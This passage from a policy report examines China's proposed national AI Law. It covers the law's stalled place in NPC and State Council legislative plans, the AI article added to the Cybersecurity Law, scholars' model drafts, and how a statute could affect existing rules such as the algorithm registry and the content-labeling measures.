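Detection software also mistakes human work for AI-generated content. Some artists on Chinese platforms now livestream themselves working to prove they made their art, after platforms flagged it as possibly AI-generated. The measures give them no procedure for challenging a wrong label. A Chinese law article, *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations"), lists the lack of rules on remedies among the measures' defects, along with overlapping responsibilities and inconsistent standards of performance.

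Yu promises strict treatment for platforms that repeatedly refuse to correct problems. It would be hard to punish a platform merely for failing to detect AI content, because the mandatory standard sets the size of a label but no minimum accuracy for detection. The only official guidance on detection is a practical guide, which OCPL describes as vague.

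## The proposed national AI law and what it would change for the existing rules

The Chinese government has not published a draft of the proposed national AI law. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) traces the project to 2023, when, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work toward an AI Law. A statute could provide the legal basis that some duties in the existing AI rules lack, and it could also replace parts of those rules.

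### Wei's reports on the drafting

In March 2025, just before that year's NPC session, *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals* (Wei, 2025) reviewed what had happened to the bills that delegates submitted a year earlier. Fang Yan and other delegates had proposed an AI Law that would, among other things, protect state secrets and prevent espionage that uses AI. The NPC committee responsible for science reported that AI legislation was a research project in the NPCSC's five-year plan and a backup project in its 2024 plan. It also disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had a "framework draft", and it promised to urge the drafters to speed up.

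This is limited progress compared with the proposed Digital Economy Promotion Law, which Wei describes in the same issue. Another committee had formed a drafting team for that law with 18 other agencies and hoped to submit a bill "as soon as possible". The committee handling the AI proposal gave no such target.

In February 2026, Wei named the AI Law among the recurring proposals left out of *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* because the latest committee reports offered no meaningful update on them. The drafters may still have been at work, since the committees do not report everything that ministries do.

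Both reports depend on the procedure for delegates' bills. A delegation, or a group of at least 30 delegates, may sponsor a bill during the NPC's annual session. After the session, the NPC's special committees study the bills, gather the views of the ministries concerned, and at the end of the year recommend what the NPCSC should do with them. The bills rarely go straight to a vote. They are useful to outsiders mainly because the committees' replies show what ministries think of an idea and how far any drafting has gone.

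In the NPCSC's annual work report, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, its chairman, Zhao Leji (2026), said that delegates submitted 269 bills in 2025. Of the legislative projects these bills covered, 27 had passed or reached the NPCSC for review, and 50 were in its annual or five-year plans. These figures overstate the delegates' influence because many bills concern projects already on the agenda. According to Wei, this was true of 53.6% of the legislative bills in 2026.

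### What a place in a legislative plan means

The NPCSC's five-year plan, which runs to 2028 and needed the Party leadership's approval, has three categories. Category I contains 79 bills that the NPCSC intends to review during its term, and Category II contains 51 that it will review if conditions become ripe. Category III covers subjects that need more research.

The plan mentions AI legislation in a paragraph at the end of Category I, not among its 130 named bills. Under that paragraph, any laws needed to advance "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" and several other Party priorities will come up for review "at the appropriate time" (translation by NPC Observer, 2023). According to NPC Observer (2023), this gave AI legislation the same priority as other Category I projects, up from Category III in the previous plan, but did not commit the legislature to considering an AI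 law.

That does not quite match Wei's 2025 newsletter, where he calls AI legislation a "research project", the same term he uses for Category III subjects such as climate change and basic labor standards. Wei was summarizing the committee's report, so the label may be the committee's. AI's formal rank is higher than the label suggests, though the slow drafting fits the label better than the rank.

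The two previous legislatures completed about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects. NPC Observer counts a project as complete once the legislature has reviewed it, even if the bill did not pass. Neither rate is a good guide to the AI Law's chances, because the legislative plan does not list an AI bill.

The NPCSC also issues an annual plan that lists bills due for further review, bills due for a first review, and backup projects. Under the NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the relevant bodies are to press ahead with research and drafting on AI, and review will depend on circumstances. A backup project can still move quickly. The same plan listed an amendment to the Lawyers Law as a backup, and the NPCSC reviewed it that August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

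The cyberbullying law, another backup project, is a closer comparison. The 2026 plan mentions cyberbullying and AI in the same clause and gives neither bill a title. On July 29, the CAC released a draft cyberbullying law that also covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). The AI Law had the same formal status but no public draft.

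### A parallel case: the low-altitude economy

Wei's February 2026 newsletter shows how ministries put off a statute without rejecting it, in a case about the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other aircraft that fly below 1,000 meters). This report, not Wei, draws the comparison with AI.

Delegates had proposed a national law to promote the industry. The regulators agreed "in principle" but replied that the industry was still moving from experimental uses to regulated development, and that other countries offered no mature experience to draw on. They preferred to meet urgent needs through various kinds of legislation, including lower-level regulations. Wei takes this to mean they thought a comprehensive statute premature. The committee agreed and added what he calls a "formulaic" recommendation to strengthen research and propose legislation at the appropriate time.

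The same reasoning could easily apply to AI, another young industry that ministries already regulate through lower-level rules. In March 2026, Minister of Justice He Rong promised faster research on legislation for both AI and the low-altitude economy, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). But the AI Law was somewhat further along, since a ministry had produced a framework draft.

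### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

Meanwhile, the NPCSC amended an existing statute, the Cybersecurity Law, to include AI on October 28, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026 (Xinhua, 2025). Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on algorithms and other key AI technologies, promotes data resources and computing infrastructure, and improves ethical norms (quoted in University of Hong Kong, *China AI Governance Triangle*, 2025). A spokesperson for the legislature also listed stronger safety regulation among the article's aims (An, *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*).

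These are commitments by the state. They do not require AI companies to register an algorithm, test a model or label a video, so companies cannot violate them and regulators cannot issue fines under them.

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in a July 2026 Legal Daily interview about the State Council's legislative plans that the amendment's new AI provisions already give the technology's healthy development a solid legal basis. That is fair as a description of policy, but it is doubtful that the amendment's AI article supplies the basis that Article 91 of the Legislation Law requires for new duties.

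The CAC could argue that its algorithm registry carries out the state's commitment to AI safety. This argument is stronger now that the Cybersecurity Law at least mentions AI. But such a general commitment could justify almost any duty. If reviewers accepted it as sufficient, Article 91 would no longer do much to limit the duties the CAC can impose.

### The project in 2026

Official language about an AI statute grew stronger during 2026, but the statute did not move up in the legislative plans. In March, Zhao told the full NPC which laws the NPCSC intended to make or revise that year, but promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI.

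The NPCSC and the State Council both released their annual legislative plans on May 11, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). In the preface to its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The plan lists 14 bills to submit to the NPCSC and another 28 in preparation, but none of them is an AI law.

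Neither the State Council's plan nor the NPCSC's names an AI bill. A bill missing only from the State Council's plan has not necessarily stalled. When China IP Law Update remarked that the Trademark Law was missing from that plan, Wei pointed out that it was in the NPCSC's.

The press nevertheless took the State Council's wording as news of a single law. In a May 2026 South China Morning Post article, *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean*, Phoebe Zhang wrote that China had confirmed for the first time that it was drawing up a "comprehensive law". But the State Council had already named a "Draft Artificial Intelligence Law" in its plans for 2023 and 2024 (Geopolitechs, 2024).

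| Year | State Council's annual plan | NPCSC's annual plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Names a Draft AI Law among bills in preparation | AI legislation is a backup project |
| 2025 | Promises to "promote the legislative work for AI development" | Includes AI legislation |
| 2026 | Promises faster "comprehensive legislation", but lists no AI bill | AI legislation is a backup project |

The State Council's 2026 plan uses the Chinese word *lifa*, which means lawmaking and can refer to one statute or several. In the same sentence, the State Council also calls for faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. The sentence seems to describe a program of several laws and regulations, perhaps including a general statute.

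Wang Hongyu, an official in the research office of the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission, similarly proposed a phased approach in a July 2024 speech that Geopolitechs recorded. The authorities would first interpret existing law to settle questions such as whether developers may train models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could legislate for particular uses, such as connected vehicles. Urgent problems would call for small, quickly passed statutes or amendments to existing ones. Wang also said a general AI law should cover the basic issues common to the field and leave the rest to special legislation.

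Geopolitechs concluded in 2024 that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years, and the forecast has not proved wrong. Wang returned to the subject in a 2026 journal article that kept to the earlier thinking but added new priorities, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

Recent legislation largely fits this approach. At its August 2026 session, the NPCSC reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Liaowang, describes local AI legislation as exploratory work for later rules on AI safety. Zhi likewise expects China to regulate AI field by field first and pass a unified law once conditions are ripe.

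Some evidence also supports the press reading. On July 31, 2026, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the State Council's planning agency, promised to speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law", using the name of a single statute. In early November, after a press conference by the same agency, Caixin reported that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. The government therefore likely wants a general AI statute eventually, but it has not shown that one is close.

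On November 6, the NPCSC ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That agreement is a treaty. The domestic AI law was still unpublished and may not have been drafted. If an AI bill took the average ten months from first review to passage, it would have to reach the NPCSC by about spring 2027 to pass before the current term ends in early 2028.

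### Scholars' drafts

Academics wrote two texts that look like drafts of the AI Law. The first, by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, appeared in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). According to Legal 500, it proposes a dedicated AI regulator, separate duties for foundation models, and licenses for high-risk AI activities.

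Scholars from several law schools published the second proposal in March 2024, and CSET published a translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). The proposal specifies when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. It would also let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and protect intellectual property in works that people make with AI. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) adds that the text gives special attention to "critical AI" and sets penalties.

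CSET's English introduction calls this text a "preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which could lead readers to mistake it for a government draft. The text's subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", describes its status more accurately. Neither text shows what the science ministry's framework draft contains, but the scholars' drafts are still useful as examples of what only higher-level legislation could do.

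### What a statute could add

Licensing would be the clearest change, since ministries cannot create permits themselves. A statute could require companies to get a license before launching a high-risk system, as the Academy's model law proposes. Regulators could then openly refuse an unsafe system instead of delaying its filing number.

A statute could also set penalties that matter to large companies. A ministry can create only small fines on its own, but the legislature could authorize much larger ones, along with confiscation of profits, suspension and closure. It could apply the same scale of penalties to recommendation algorithms and chatbots.

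A national AI law could also create new duties, though this benefit is less visible. It could require users to declare AI-made content, or companion apps to protect adults from emotional dependence, without stretching a law on networks or data to cover the subject. It could also settle who pays when an AI system causes harm and when developers may use copyrighted works. Ministries cannot settle such questions alone, because the Legislation Law reserves the basic civil system for statutes.

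If the AI Law consisted mainly of commitments like those in Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, it would add little to regulators' powers. Wang's preference for a general law on common issues makes this a real possibility. But even a short statute could help a great deal if it included one clear sentence requiring certain providers to register their algorithms and empowering the CAC to set the details.

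### What would happen to the existing rules

The existing rules would stay in force after an AI Law took effect until the agencies or the legislature repealed them, but the law would prevail wherever the two conflicted. The agencies would then have to amend the conflicting provisions, and the Ministry of Justice could press them to do so through recording and review.

The national AI law would most likely give the algorithm registry a firmer legal basis. Zhi recommends moving the systems for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules to higher legislation when the time is right, to give them more authority and make enforcement more effective. That would address the main legal objection to the registry. It would also make the registry harder to change, since the CAC could no longer rewrite its basic terms by ministerial order.

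The deep synthesis provisions and the labeling measures refer regulators to penalties in other legislation, so new penalties in the AI Law could apply to the conduct these rules cover without the rules being amended. The algorithm provisions set their own fine, but it applies only where statutes and administrative regulations provide no penalty. If the AI Law penalized a failure to file, the fine would no longer apply to that failure.

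Some of this could happen without an AI Law. The State Council's 2026 plan includes a revision of its measures on internet information services, while the AI Law has no named place on the 2026 agenda. The algorithm and deep synthesis provisions both cite these measures, an administrative regulation, as a legal basis. The China IP Law Update translation lists the CAC as one of the revision's three drafters. If the revision included an article on algorithm filing, it could supply the missing basis for the registry.
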